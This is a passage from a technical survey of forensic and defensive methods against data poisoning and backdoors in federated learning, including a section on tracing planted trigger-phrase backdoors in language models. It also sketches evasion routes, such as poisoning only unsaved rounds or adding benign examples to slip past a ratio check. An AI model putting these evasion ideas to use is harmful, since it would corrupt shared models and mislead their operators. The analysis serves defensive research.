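| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet split | Comparing groups | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| | FedGT in every round | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| | Cosine score, no secure aggregation | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Skin lesions | Comparing groups | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | FedGT in every round | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | Cosine score, no secure aggregation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

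Comparing groups does well for a method without access to individual updates, and on the Dirichlet split it beats the cosine score, which uses them. However, its results vary a lot. With one attacker on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.36, so the method must have failed badly in some of them. All the tests had at least one attacker, so they do not show how often the method flags a client when every client is honest.

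The same scores also rank clients by data quality. Xhemrishi and colleagues gave each client a different share of random labels and checked how well the order of the scores matched the order of data quality. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, group comparison reached 0.94 when clients had similar data and 0.79 on the Dirichlet split, where leave-one-out reached 0.61. An operator could put scores of this quality in a clean reference and compare them in the same way. The groups would have to follow the same schedule in every run, because a client's points depend on which other clients are in its groups.

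Repeating the run reduces privacy. Near the end of training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so sums over different groups in neighbouring rounds can together reveal more than either does alone. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave this problem open. Ten clean runs on the same data would give the server many more such sums.

### Before calling a change malicious

Suppose the comparison flags client 1, as in the example. The easiest next step is to rerun the training, because one honest score in twenty falls outside its band by chance. If the change persists, the operator can check for changes on its own side, such as a different software version, validation set or list of participants. These would usually shift several clients' raw scores at once.

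Then it helps to find out what has changed. Where the server can see individual updates, it can measure how well client 1's model recognises each class and compare this with the clean run. With secure aggregation, it can do the same for each group, as Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest for finding the class under attack. A model that has become worse at every class is consistent with a broken instrument or random errors. One that now classifies every melanoma as a mole is consistent with a label-flipping attack, or with a clinic that has misread its new coding rules.

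As with hospital C, only evidence from outside the training can separate the last two. The operator can ask client 1 what changed and when, and check the answer against the client's records. For example, if a hospital reports that it installed a new scanner the week before its score fell, others can verify that. An accusation of malice needs proof of a deliberate act, such as logs showing that someone rewrote labels in bulk without a clinical reason, or training software that differs from the agreed version. It would also be suspicious, though not conclusive, if several clients changed in the same way on the same day with no common supplier or event to explain it.

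## FLForensics: a second score as a control

A clean reference run helps only operators who recorded one before anything went wrong. FLForensics instead applies once a poisoned model is in use and someone has caught it making a strange mistake. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method starts from that one wrong prediction and works out which clients caused it. They first released the work in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

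Scores based on overall accuracy barely reflect a well-targeted attack. Scoring each client's contribution to a single prediction avoids this weakness, but honest clients can also push the model towards the attackers' wrong answer. FLForensics therefore gives each client a second score, on a different input, as a control.

### Each client's share in one wrong answer

In the earlier backdoor example, the model labels any photo with a white square in the corner "bird". Someone finds a photo of an airplane with the square that the model has labeled "bird". This photo is the target input $x$, and "bird" is the target label $y$. Let $\ell(x,y;w)$ be the cross-entropy loss of a model with parameters $w$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. Because $y$ is the wrong label, a low loss means that the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer.

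Training took this loss from $\ell(x,y;w_0)$ down to $\ell(x,y;w_R)$ after $R$ rounds. One round changes the parameters only a little, so the gradient predicts its effect fairly well:

$$\ell(x,y;w_{t+1}) \approx \ell(x,y;w_t) + \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top (w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

When these approximations are added up over all rounds, the losses in between cancel:

$$\ell(x,y;w_0) - \ell(x,y;w_R) \approx -\sum_t \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top (w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

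To find client $k$'s part, the server replaces the actual change in the model with the change that client $k$'s update $\Delta_k^t$ would have made by itself. With $\alpha_t$ for the server's learning rate, this gives the influence score

$$s_k = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top \Delta_k^t ,$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of rounds for which the server saved the global model and the clients' updates. These rounds are the checkpoints. A client that sat out a checkpoint round adds nothing for it.

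For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient at some checkpoint is $(-3, 1)$ and $\alpha_t = 1$. A client with the update $(0.2, -0.1)$ gets a score of $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$, because its update would lower the loss by about $0.7$, making "bird" more likely. A client with the reverse update gets $-0.7$.

The calculation needs one gradient per checkpoint and no validation set, so it takes far less computation than a Shapley value. If the server saves every round, all clients take part and the aggregation rule is a plain average, then the mean of the clients' scores equals the estimated fall in loss. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues rescale every update to length 1, which breaks this equality but stops a client from changing its score simply by multiplying its update. FLForensics made no errors when attackers multiplied their updates by anything from 0.5 to 40.

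FLForensics requires the server to store client updates, which takes space and creates privacy risks. The server saved every tenth round by default, which came to 150 checkpoints and 15 gigabytes for 100 clients on CIFAR-10. With only ten checkpoints, FLForensics still caught every attacker but flagged 3.8% of the honest clients. Federated forensics methods typically assume that the server stored gradient information during training, as *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes. Secure aggregation rules out storing this information for each client. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that stored updates add risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

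### Clients with many birds

Suppose one honest client is a birdwatching society whose photos mostly show birds. Its updates make the model more likely to predict "bird" for almost any input, including an airplane with a white square. Its influence score is then as high as an attacker's, although none of its photos contain the trigger.

The server can measure this general push separately. It picks a second input $x'$ that has nothing to do with the attack, keeps the label "bird", and calculates

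$$s'_k = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x',y;w_t)^\top \Delta_k^t .$$

This control input can be a real photo of a bird or an image of random pixels. The birdwatchers score high on both inputs, because they push the model towards "bird" on every input. The attackers score high on the target input and low on the control, because their poisoned examples mainly teach the model about the white square. Honest clients with few bird photos score low on both.

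Both scores come from the same saved updates, so comparing them doesn't require an earlier clean run. Random inputs worked about as well as real ones for the second score in most of the experiments. Real inputs reduced the false alarm rate from 3.8% to 1.3% in one attack on a set of tweets, and raised it from 0% to 1.3% in one attack on CIFAR-10, a difference of one client.

### Clusters and ratios

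Each client is now a point $(s_k, s'_k)$, and the server groups the points with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense regions. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself and labels isolated points as outliers, so it does not force the clients into two groups as FedSV does. Before measuring distances, the server divides each score by its range over all clients. Otherwise the clusters would depend almost entirely on the score with larger values.

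The server treats a cluster as suspect if its average $s_k$ is positive. For each suspect cluster, it divides the sum of the control scores by the sum of the target scores. It then computes the same ratio over all suspect clusters together and flags each suspect cluster whose ratio is no higher than the overall one.

Suppose that there are two suspect clusters of equal size, one of attackers and one of birdwatchers.

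| Cluster | Average target score | Average control score | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | Flag |
| Honest clients rich in birds | 7 | 9 | 1.29 | Clear |
| Both together | 7.5 | 5 | 0.67 | Threshold |

The target scores of 8 and 7 are too close to separate the two groups reliably, but the groups' ratios differ by a factor of ten. A third cluster of honest clients with scores around $(-3, -2)$ would never be suspected, since its target score is negative.

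For outliers, the algorithm doesn't check that $s_k$ is positive before flagging those whose ratio $s'_k/s_k$ is at or below the threshold. An honest outlier with scores of $(-2, 5)$ has a ratio of $-2.5$, so the server would flag it, even though its updates made the wrong answer less likely. Excluding outliers with a negative target score before this step would prevent this error.

### The test always flags someone

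The overall ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios. If cluster $j$ has the sums $S_j$ and $S'_j$ and the ratio $r_j = S'_j/S_j$, then

$$\frac{\sum_j S'_j}{\sum_j S_j} = \sum_j \frac{S_j}{\sum_i S_i}\, r_j .$$

Every suspect cluster has a positive $S_j$, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The weighted average of the ratios can't be lower than the smallest one, so at least one suspect cluster has a ratio at or below the threshold, and the server flags it. If there is only one suspect cluster, its ratio equals the threshold, and the server flags it regardless of its scores.

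This is harmless when attackers caused the wrong prediction. But suppose the model mistakes a kite for a bird and nobody has poisoned anything. The birdwatchers score $(7, 9)$ again, and another honest cluster of the same size scores $(5, 8)$. The overall ratio is $17/12 = 1.42$, and the server flags the birdwatchers because their ratio, still 1.29, is below it. In the earlier example, the server cleared them with the same scores because the attackers' scores had lowered the threshold to 0.67.

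Two of the CIFAR-10 experiments look like cases of this. In one, the trigger was only 2×2 white pixels and fooled the model 0.1% of the time. In the other, the trigger was black and never worked. Each time, FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and flagged ten of the 80 honest clients (12.5%). Jia and colleagues reasonably take these results as evidence that the method works whenever the attack works, but in each experiment it would have accused ten honest participants over an attack that had little or no effect.

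FLForensics therefore needs a separate way to establish that an attack caused the wrong prediction. Jia and colleagues leave this to manual inspection or existing detectors, but also propose their own check. If the ratios of all suspect clusters lie between 0.2 and 5, the clusters' scores for the target and control inputs are similar, and the server should treat the mistake as an ordinary one. In a test on 50 wrong predictions caused by an attack and 50 with other causes, the check correctly classified 96% of the first group and 98% of the second.

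Those rates are less reassuring for a model that makes many ordinary mistakes. The CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 17% of images wrong without any trigger. If an operator checks 1,000 wrong predictions, ten of which come from an attack, the check sends forward about 10 real cases and 20 ordinary mistakes. In two thirds of the cases sent forward, the server would flag clients for an error that no attacker caused. Wrong predictions are much more likely to come from an attack if the operator has other evidence of one, such as a visible trigger or the same strange mistake on many similar inputs.

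The check also gives attackers an easier way to escape. Attackers with scores of $(8, 2)$ have a ratio of 0.25, which the ratio test would flag next to the birdwatchers' 1.29. But the check comes first, and it would dismiss the mistake as ordinary because 0.25 lies between 0.2 and 5. The attackers could raise their control score by adding genuine bird photos to their training data, which need not weaken the backdoor. The paper does not test this strategy.

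### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues prove that attackers have lower ratios than honest clients among clients with positive target scores. The proof starts from a definition of a poisoning attack. For any attacker $a$, any honest client $h$ and any checkpoint $t$, it requires

$$\ell(x,y;w_t+\Delta_a^t) \le \ell(x,y;w_t+\Delta_h^t) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell(x',y;w_t+\Delta_a^t) \ge \ell(x',y;w_t+\Delta_h^t).$$

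The proof assumes that an attacker's update always helps the wrong answer at least as much as an honest update does, and never helps the control more than an honest update does. It also assumes that the loss changes linearly near the current model, that all clients take part in every checkpoint round, and that the control is a real input with the target label. A further theorem shows that honest clients with many examples of the target label score at least as high on the target input as other honest clients, assuming their local models are more likely to give that input the target label.

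The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. When the losses are linear, the two inequalities become inequalities between the scores, and adding these up over the checkpoints proves it. But the definition is easy to violate. An attacker with many real bird photos will improve the model on the control more than an honest client with none. An attacker that imitates an honest dataset, as hospital C does, also falls outside the theorem. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice and rely on experiments for such cases. In the experiments, the control is usually an image of random pixels, which the theorems do not cover.

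Even when every assumption holds, the theorems guarantee only the order of the ratios, so the threshold can still fall in the wrong place. Suppose there are two clusters of attackers, with scores of $(20, 0)$ and $(8, 5)$, and a cluster of birdwatchers at $(7, 9)$, all of the same size. The overall ratio is $14/35 = 0.4$, so the server flags the first attackers but clears the second, whose ratio is 0.625. The server can also flag honest clients. If the three clusters are instead attackers at $(8, 1)$, birdwatchers at $(7, 9)$ and other honest clients at $(2, 14)$, the threshold rises to 1.41 and the server flags the birdwatchers along with the attackers. A threshold of this kind works only if there is a wide gap between the ratios of attackers and honest clients, which has to be checked empirically.

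### Five datasets, three attacks

The experiments used CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Sentiment140 (tweets labeled by mood) and ImageNet-Fruits (photos of ten kinds of fruit). There were 100 clients, or 40 for ImageNet-Fruits, and 20% of them were malicious and attacked in every round. For the image datasets, Jia and colleagues divided the clients into one group per class and gave each group half of the images of its class, so about half of each client's images came from a single class. For Sentiment140, each client received the tweets of a random set of users.

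Two of the three attacks, Scaling and ALIE ("a little is enough"), plant a trigger. In Scaling, malicious clients train on copies of their data with the trigger and the target label. They can then enlarge their updates, but by default they did not. ALIE uses the same poisoned data, but malicious clients compute their updates by solving an optimization problem. In the Edge attack, which has no trigger, they add unusual inputs with the wrong label, such as photos of unripe bananas labelled "cucumber", and the model then mislabels similar photos in the same way.

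The table gives the share of honest clients that FLForensics flagged, and the share that a version without the control flagged.

| Dataset | Scaling, no control | Scaling, control | ALIE, no control | ALIE, control | Edge, no control | Edge, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| MNIST | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
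| Sentiment140 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 12.5% | 0% | 15.6% | 0% | 12.5% | 3.1% |

A false-alarm rate of 12.5% means flagging ten of the 80 honest clients, or four of 32 in the fruit dataset. In the image datasets, the group that holds half of the images with the target label has the same number of clients, so the version without the control was probably flagging that whole group.

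FLForensics also caught nearly every attacker. It missed two of 20 in the Edge attack on CIFAR-10 and one of eight in the Edge attack on the fruit images. It missed none in the other 13 combinations of attack and dataset. Detection accuracy, the share of all clients classified correctly, was never below 95%. When Jia and colleagues removed the flagged clients and retrained the CIFAR-10 model after the Edge attack, the attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy on normal images rose slightly.

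Each figure describes one wrong prediction, picked at random for each dataset, and the paper does not report how results varied over repeated runs. Attackers made up at least 10% of the clients in every federation, so the false-alarm rates do not apply to a federation in which all clients are honest.

Defences that work during training did much worse. The median rule raised the success rate of the Scaling attack on CIFAR-10 from 68% under FedAvg to 93%. In the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, flagged every honest client and none of the attackers.

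Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on CIFAR-10 with increasingly uneven client data. It made no errors with IID data or when one class made up 30% or 50% of each client's images. At 70%, it still raised no false alarms but missed three of the 20 attackers. The paper does not report results above 70%, including the extreme of 100%, where each client has a single class. None of the tested splits contains a Maverick, a client that is the only holder of a class. Such a client is the most likely to look like an attacker when the target label is its own class. Increasing the number of attackers had less effect. With 40% of clients malicious, the server missed 5% of them and flagged no honest clients.

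FLForensics works with several aggregation rules, since it needs only the saved updates and models. Under the trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust, its results on CIFAR-10 matched those under FedAvg. Under FLAME, it flagged 3.8% of honest clients in the Scaling attack and 10% in the Edge attack. Jia and colleagues explain that the Scaling attack is less effective under FLAME, so the attackers stand out less.

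### Attackers who hold back

An attacker who knows about FLForensics could poison only some of the rounds. When malicious clients attacked in each round with 50% probability, the backdoor worked 55% of the time, while FLForensics missed two of the 20 attackers and flagged one honest client. At 20% probability, FLForensics missed seven attackers, but the backdoor worked only 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for the attacker, who can avoid detection only by making the attack weaker.

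FLForensics also tested attacks in every second, fifth or tenth round. It made no errors at the first two frequencies, and the backdoor succeeded in 73% of cases. But the server saved every tenth round, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10. If both schedules started in the same round, every saved round was an attack round, which is the easiest case for the server. An attacker that learned the schedule could behave honestly in the saved rounds and poison all the others. The scores would then contain little evidence against it. The server can prevent this by choosing the checkpoints at random and keeping them secret.

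Jia and colleagues found FLForensics ineffective against untargeted attacks. These attacks make the model wrong on inputs of all kinds, so the input under investigation differs little from the control. The method worked on a clean-label attack, in which attackers alter the images but leave the labels correct. It caught all the attackers but also flagged five honest clients.

A fruit wholesaler whose staff mistook unripe bananas for cucumbers would, like hospital C, send the same updates as an attacker, here one using the Edge attack. FLForensics would correctly trace the model's mistake to the wholesaler but wrongly classify it as malicious. The control rules out one innocent explanation for a high score, that the client has many honest examples of the target label, but not honest labelling errors.

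### Other ways to trace a prediction

Other methods trace predictions to clients without a control. TraceFL, which Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, describe as a debugging tool, works on individual neurons. FedAvg averages each neuron's weights over the clients, and the neuron's input from the previous layer is the same for everyone, so its output before the activation function splits exactly into one part per client. If $z_i$ are the neuron's inputs, $u_{k,i}$ its weights in client $k$'s model, and $c$ the gradient of the prediction with respect to the neuron's output, then client $k$'s contribution through this neuron is

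$$c \cdot \frac{n_k}{n} \sum_i u_{k,i}\, z_i .$$

The server sums these contributions over all neurons, giving more weight to later layers, and converts the totals into shares that add up to 1. It holds the client with the largest share responsible. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar report an average accuracy of 99% across six image and text datasets, with up to 1,000 clients.

Most of these tests traced correct predictions, and TraceFL passed if the client it named had training data with the predicted label. That makes sense for deciding whom to reward, but FLForensics uses the control to clear innocent clients that have many examples of the predicted label. In a separate test on wrong predictions, one of ten clients had flipped a label, for example by marking images of cancer-associated tissue as fat. TraceFL found this client in 99.3% of cases on average, compared with 32% for an earlier tool, FedDebug,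 on the image datasets. Its accuracy was 100% for all the images, so it did not wrongly name honest clients with many examples of the wrong label there. However, there was always one faulty client to find, and TraceFL always names a client, so the test can't show which one it would name for an ordinary mistake.

Tracing is harder in language models, because an answer consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words) and may come from what the model learned before the clients trained it. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to these models. For each token, the server computes what certain layers, only two in each of the model's last few blocks, would output with each client's weights. It multiplies this output by the gradient of the token's score, then adds up the results over the whole answer.

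To know the right answer in advance, Gill and colleagues planted a trigger phrase and a fixed refusal sentence at two of six clients. ProToken had to name one of these two when the model gave the refusal. Across four small models and four subjects, it did so 98.6% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 40% to 100%. The low results came mostly from the first rounds, when the backdoor was still weak. With 55 clients, 25 of whom had the trigger, accuracy was 92% for one model and 95% for another. A random guess would be right a third of the time with six clients and 45% of the time with 55. Without the gradient, single layers reached 35.7%, which Gill and colleagues call a meaningful signal, but this is barely better than the one-third expected from guessing.

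ProToken has no control input either, and the researchers tested it only on answers that the trigger had produced. A client that honestly trained on many refusals, such as a bank that must decline to give investment advice, might also get a high score for a refusal. The server could adapt the control from FLForensics by scoring every client a second time on a similar refusal to a prompt without the trigger. It could then investigate only clients whose first score is much higher than their second.

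Like FLForensics, *UTrace* (2024) starts from one misclassification and a record of the training. It ranks users by responsibility, so the operator still has to choose a cutoff. *FedAttr* (2026) addresses the narrower question of which client fine-tuned a language model on documents that carry a hidden watermark. The watermark partly serves as a control, since a client that never used the documents should not show its signal, however unusual its other data are. Unlike FLForensics, TraceFL and ProToken, FedAttr works under secure aggregation. It estimates each client's update indirectly, scores the estimates for traces of the watermark, and combines the evidence over many rounds.

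## Trusted data, trusted clients and early rounds as substitutes

To record a clean reference run, an operator must be sure that every client is honest throughout several complete training runs. Few operators can do that, and the control input in FLForensics helps only once the model has made a suspicious mistake. Other defences use references that are easier to obtain. The server can collect a small clean dataset, start from one client that it knows to be honest, or learn what a normal update looks like from public data or the first rounds of training. Most of these methods apply one standard to all clients, whereas a clean run records what is normal for each client. An honest client with unusual data can therefore fail the test in every round.

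### A small clean dataset

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server trains in every round, as a client would, on about 100 clean examples called the root dataset. The operator can produce such a small set itself. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, whose employees typed on its phone keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction.

The server's own update $\Delta_0$ then serves as the yardstick. Each client gets a trust score, which is the cosine between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

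$$\mathrm{TS}_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big).$$

The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes the mean, weighted by trust:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\, \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{TS}_k\, \bar\Delta_k}{\sum_k \mathrm{TS}_k}, \qquad \bar\Delta_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the server's learning rate. A client that multiplies its update by 100 gains nothing, because the server scales it back. Nor does a client gain by overstating its number of examples, since the formula leaves dataset sizes out.

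In a model with two parameters, suppose that the server's update is $(1, 0)$ and three clients send updates of length 1.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest client | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 57% |
| Honest client with unusual data | (−0.2, 0.98) | −0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Mild attacker | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 43% |

The combined update is $(0.71, 0)$. The attacker has cancelled the ordinary client's contribution in the second direction, and the honest minority client has no influence. The score measures agreement with the server along a single direction, so an attacker can add any component at right angles to that direction as long as its update also moves some way along it.

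FLTrust worked well in tests by Cao and colleagues on six datasets with 20% malicious clients. Under untargeted attacks, including one designed specifically against FLTrust, its test error was never more than 0.04 above that of FedAvg without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack designed against FLTrust raised its error from 0.18 to 0.20 and the median rule's from 0.25 to 0.82. On an uneven split of MNIST, FLTrust withstood the standard attacks even when 90% of clients were malicious. Rules that compare clients only with one another have no such protection against a malicious majority. The clients' data still improved the model, since training on the 100 root examples alone gave an error of 0.21, against 0.05 for FLTrust.

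These results provide little evidence about honest clients with unusual data. Cao and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a fixed distance of the best one for any number of attackers, but they assume that the server's data and every client's data come from the same distribution, which rules out such clients.

One experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that honest clients did lose their weight. When they kept negative trust scores instead of setting them to zero, the error on the uneven MNIST split rose from 0.05 to 0.28 with no attacker present. This change could affect the error only if some cosines were negative, so some honest updates must have pointed away from the server's in at least some rounds, and FLTrust gave them no weight in those rounds.

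Cao and colleagues also tested unrepresentative root datasets by drawing a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class and measuring the test error. A 10% share makes the root dataset balanced.

| Share of root examples from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uneven split, no attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, uneven split, label flipping | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
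| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, label flipping | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerates a moderate bias in its root dataset. But when 80 of the 100 root examples come from one class, the CIFAR-10 model does no better than random guessing, even without an attack. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset, which could happen if the operator collects it from the internet or an insider tampers with it.

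*FoggyTrust* (2026) makes the same objection to FLTrust as Gangwal and colleagues, that it misjudges honest outliers. On a Dirichlet split of MNIST with $\alpha = 0.5$, Gangwal and colleagues found that FLTrust needed more than 2,000 root examples, over three times as many as a client held, to match their own method, KeTS. Part of the gap between 100 and 2,000 root examples may come from the training settings. Cao and colleagues' clients took one training step per round, while Gangwal and colleagues' clients made five passes over their data. A server that makes five passes over 100 images may overfit them.

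Some operators can set aside a larger root dataset. In *Federated Art Chase*, the provider had trained the first version of its model on clean data, so it could easily hold back 1,000 images. More images make the server's update less random, but they do not help a client whose kind of data the provider never collected.

### Every validation set is a reference

FLTrust's trust score is closely related to a score from a validation set. If the server takes one small training step on its clean data, its update is $\Delta_0 = -\beta \nabla \ell(w_t)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on those data and $\beta$ the size of the step. Adding client $k$'s update to the model then changes this loss by approximately

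$$\nabla \ell(w_t)^\top \Delta_k = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \Delta_0^\top \Delta_k .$$

The cosine is positive when the client's update would lower the loss on the server's examples, and negative when the update would raise that loss. A trust score of zero therefore means that the update makes the model worse on the server's data, even if it improves the model for the client's own patients.

Shapley values and leave-one-out scores have the same blind spot, as the example of hospital C showed. It also affects RONI, which *FedGraM* (2025) describes as a defence that uses leave-one-out scores to remove the clients that most increase the error on a validation set.

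The size of the trusted set matters most for rare classes. If a disease makes up 1% of all cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case a Maverick with the only data on that disease cannot earn credit for it. A sample of 1,024 would contain about ten cases. If the Maverick taught the model to recognise half of them, accuracy on the whole set would rise by only about half a percentage point, which random variation could easily hide.

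A large validation set also doesn't protect honest clients if the rule for using the scores is too strict. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) describes a defence for network intrusion detection whose server holds at least 1,024 clean samples. The score combines a client's accuracy on these samples with how closely its model's internal features and outputs match those of a model the server trained. The server keeps the $N-2f$ highest-scoring of $N$ clients. If $f$ is the number of attackers to guard against, a server that has 20 clients and allows for four attackers drops eight clients in every round, and at least four of them are honest.

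*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) tries to be more lenient by comparing each client's gain on the validation data with other clients' gains in the same round, so that a client is not rejected merely because its update lowers performance. But the server still kept fewer honest clients when the Dirichlet parameter fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The overall acceptance rates do not show which honest clients it rejected, or whether those with small or very uneven datasets were rejected most often. The paper recommends putting doubtful clients on probation instead of applying one permanent threshold.

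### A client's own past

KeTS avoids a common standard by comparing each client's update $u_k^t$ only with that client's previous one. If the two point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their cosine $S_k$ is not negative, the client receives the penalty

$$P_k = (1 - S_k) + \lVert u_k^t - u_k^{t-1} \rVert .$$

Every client starts with a trust score of 1 and loses $0.1\,P_k$ each round. If the cosine is negative, the score drops to zero and the server never selects the client again. In each round, the server estimates how the trust scores are distributed, finds the last dip between two groups of scores, and averages only the clients above it.

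Gangwal and colleagues tested KeTS against six untargeted attacks in which 20% of clients were malicious and could see everyone's updates. Averaged over the attacks, it was more accurate than the next-best defence by over 24% on MNIST, 14% on Fashion-MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, it was almost as accurate as FedAvg on MNIST, at 83.67% against 83.77%.

This rule does not penalize unusual but steady data, which is its main advantage over FLTrust. It is harder on honest clients whose updates vary. If consecutive updates have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and are 0.2 apart, the penalty is 0.3, and at that rate the client's trust runs out after 34 rounds. Trust never recovers, so a client whose small dataset makes its updates noisy may lose it by chance. In the tests, the average trust score of honest clients stayed stable, but the scores of a few may have fallen.

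Honest clients whose updates change suddenly are at greater risk. In one test, attackers switched partway through from poisoned to honest updates, and KeTS reduced the trust of all of them to zero because of the sudden change. The updates of a hospital that corrects a labelling error midway could change just as suddenly.

KeTS can also miss attackers who behave consistently. On Fashion-MNIST, its model reached only 30.0% accuracy under sign flipping and 60.5% under label flipping, compared with 65.1% for FLTrust under both attacks. Gangwal and colleagues therefore propose a second version that also discards updates that differ too much from a running average of past global updates. It reached 73.2% under sign flipping and 72.2% under label flipping. However, it assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and it again compares honest outliers with the majority, which the first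 version was meant to avoid. That comparison matters less under the fairly mild Dirichlet split ($\alpha = 2$) used to test the second version.

### One trusted client

Instead of trusting data, an operator can trust a client and look for others like it. In *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) start from one baseline client that they consider completely safe. They designed the defence for attackers that create poisoned data with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces fake examples and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Such data look legitimate, so models trained on them are close to those from honest clients.

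The server collects each client's models over 80 rounds and compresses each model to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the models vary most. Each client becomes a cloud of points with a centre $c_k$ and a footprint $d_k$, the average distance of its points from the centre. Other clients join the baseline if their centre is within four baseline footprints of the first client's and their footprint is no more than three times as large. The server averages the centres and footprints of the baseline group to get $c$ and $d$, and gives every client an abnormality score:

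$$h_k = \frac{\lVert c_k - c \rVert}{d} + 2\,\lvert d - d_k \rvert .$$

It flags a client whose score exceeds $\delta$ times the median score, where $\delta$ lies between 1 and 3.

The second term detects GAN attacks. In a test with 20 clients, the attackers' centres lay among the honest ones, but the attackers' footprints were 0.92 to 1.35, compared with 3.29 to 8.33 for honest clients. A GAN produces similar examples, so the attacker's models vary less. An honest client with few or repetitive examples, such as a sensor that measures the same machine all day, might also have a small footprint.

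When six of the 20 clients were malicious, the server caught all six if they flipped labels and an average of 5.8 if they used a GAN attack. A simpler defence, which looks for outliers after the same compression, caught an average of only 0.9 GAN attackers. Sun and colleagues count the attackers caught but not the honest clients flagged, and all their detection tests used IID data.

The scores reported for each client give some idea of how common false alarms would be. In the label-flipping test, the four attackers scored between 8.17 and 9.13 and the 16 honest clients between 0.65 and 4.18, with a median of 2.26 over all 20. With $\delta = 2$, the cut-off of 4.51 separates the two groups. With $\delta = 1.5$, the server flags one honest client, and with $\delta = 1.2$ it flags five. Honest clients' scores would presumably spread further if their data were uneven.

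Suppose the baseline client's models are centred at $(0,0)$ with a footprint of 3, which lets clients within a distance of 12 join. Of the other 19 clients, 11 are ordinary and lie within 3 of the centre, five are label flippers about 27 away (roughly the distance in the test), and three are honest hospitals with rare diseases, 30 away. If all footprints are equal, the flippers score about 9 and the hospitals 10. The median is at most 1, so the cut-off is at most 3, and the server flags the three honest hospitals along with the five flippers.

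The baseline group cannot correct this error, since it admits only clients that resemble the first one. Adding more of them makes the baseline more precise but not more diverse. The result also depends on which client comes first. If one of the three hospitals were the safe client, the ordinary clients would be the outliers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the server itself can serve as the baseline client, but then the reference is the server's own data, which has the same limits as FLTrust's.

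### The first rounds of training

*GShield* takes its reference from the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds of the same training run, which it calls safe rounds and assumes to contain no attackers. In each safe round, the server computes the cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients and splits the clients into two clusters. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in the denser cluster and averages only that cluster's updates. After the last safe round, it combines these means and standard deviations into a single normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. From then on, it accepts a client only if the client's similarity lies within a set number of standard deviations of $\mu$.

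This uses much less computation than a separate clean run, but it excludes honest clients from the start. If nobody attacks in the safe rounds, every client in the discarded cluster is honest. The paper presents these clients as outliers with low-quality updates, but a hospital whose patients have a rare disease can just as easily end up in that cluster.

Discarding clients also makes the reference too narrow. Suppose 25 honest clients take part in a round, 17 with similarities around 0.80 and eight with similarities around 0.50, each group with a standard deviation of 0.05. GShield learns its range from the 17 alone, and at 1.96 standard deviations it accepts scores from 0.70 to 0.90. It then rejects the other eight in every later round. If it had used all 25, it would accept scores from 0.41 to 1.00, which would include nearly all of the eight. The wider range would also let more attackers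 through, and only a separate range for each client, as in a clean run, avoids this trade-off.

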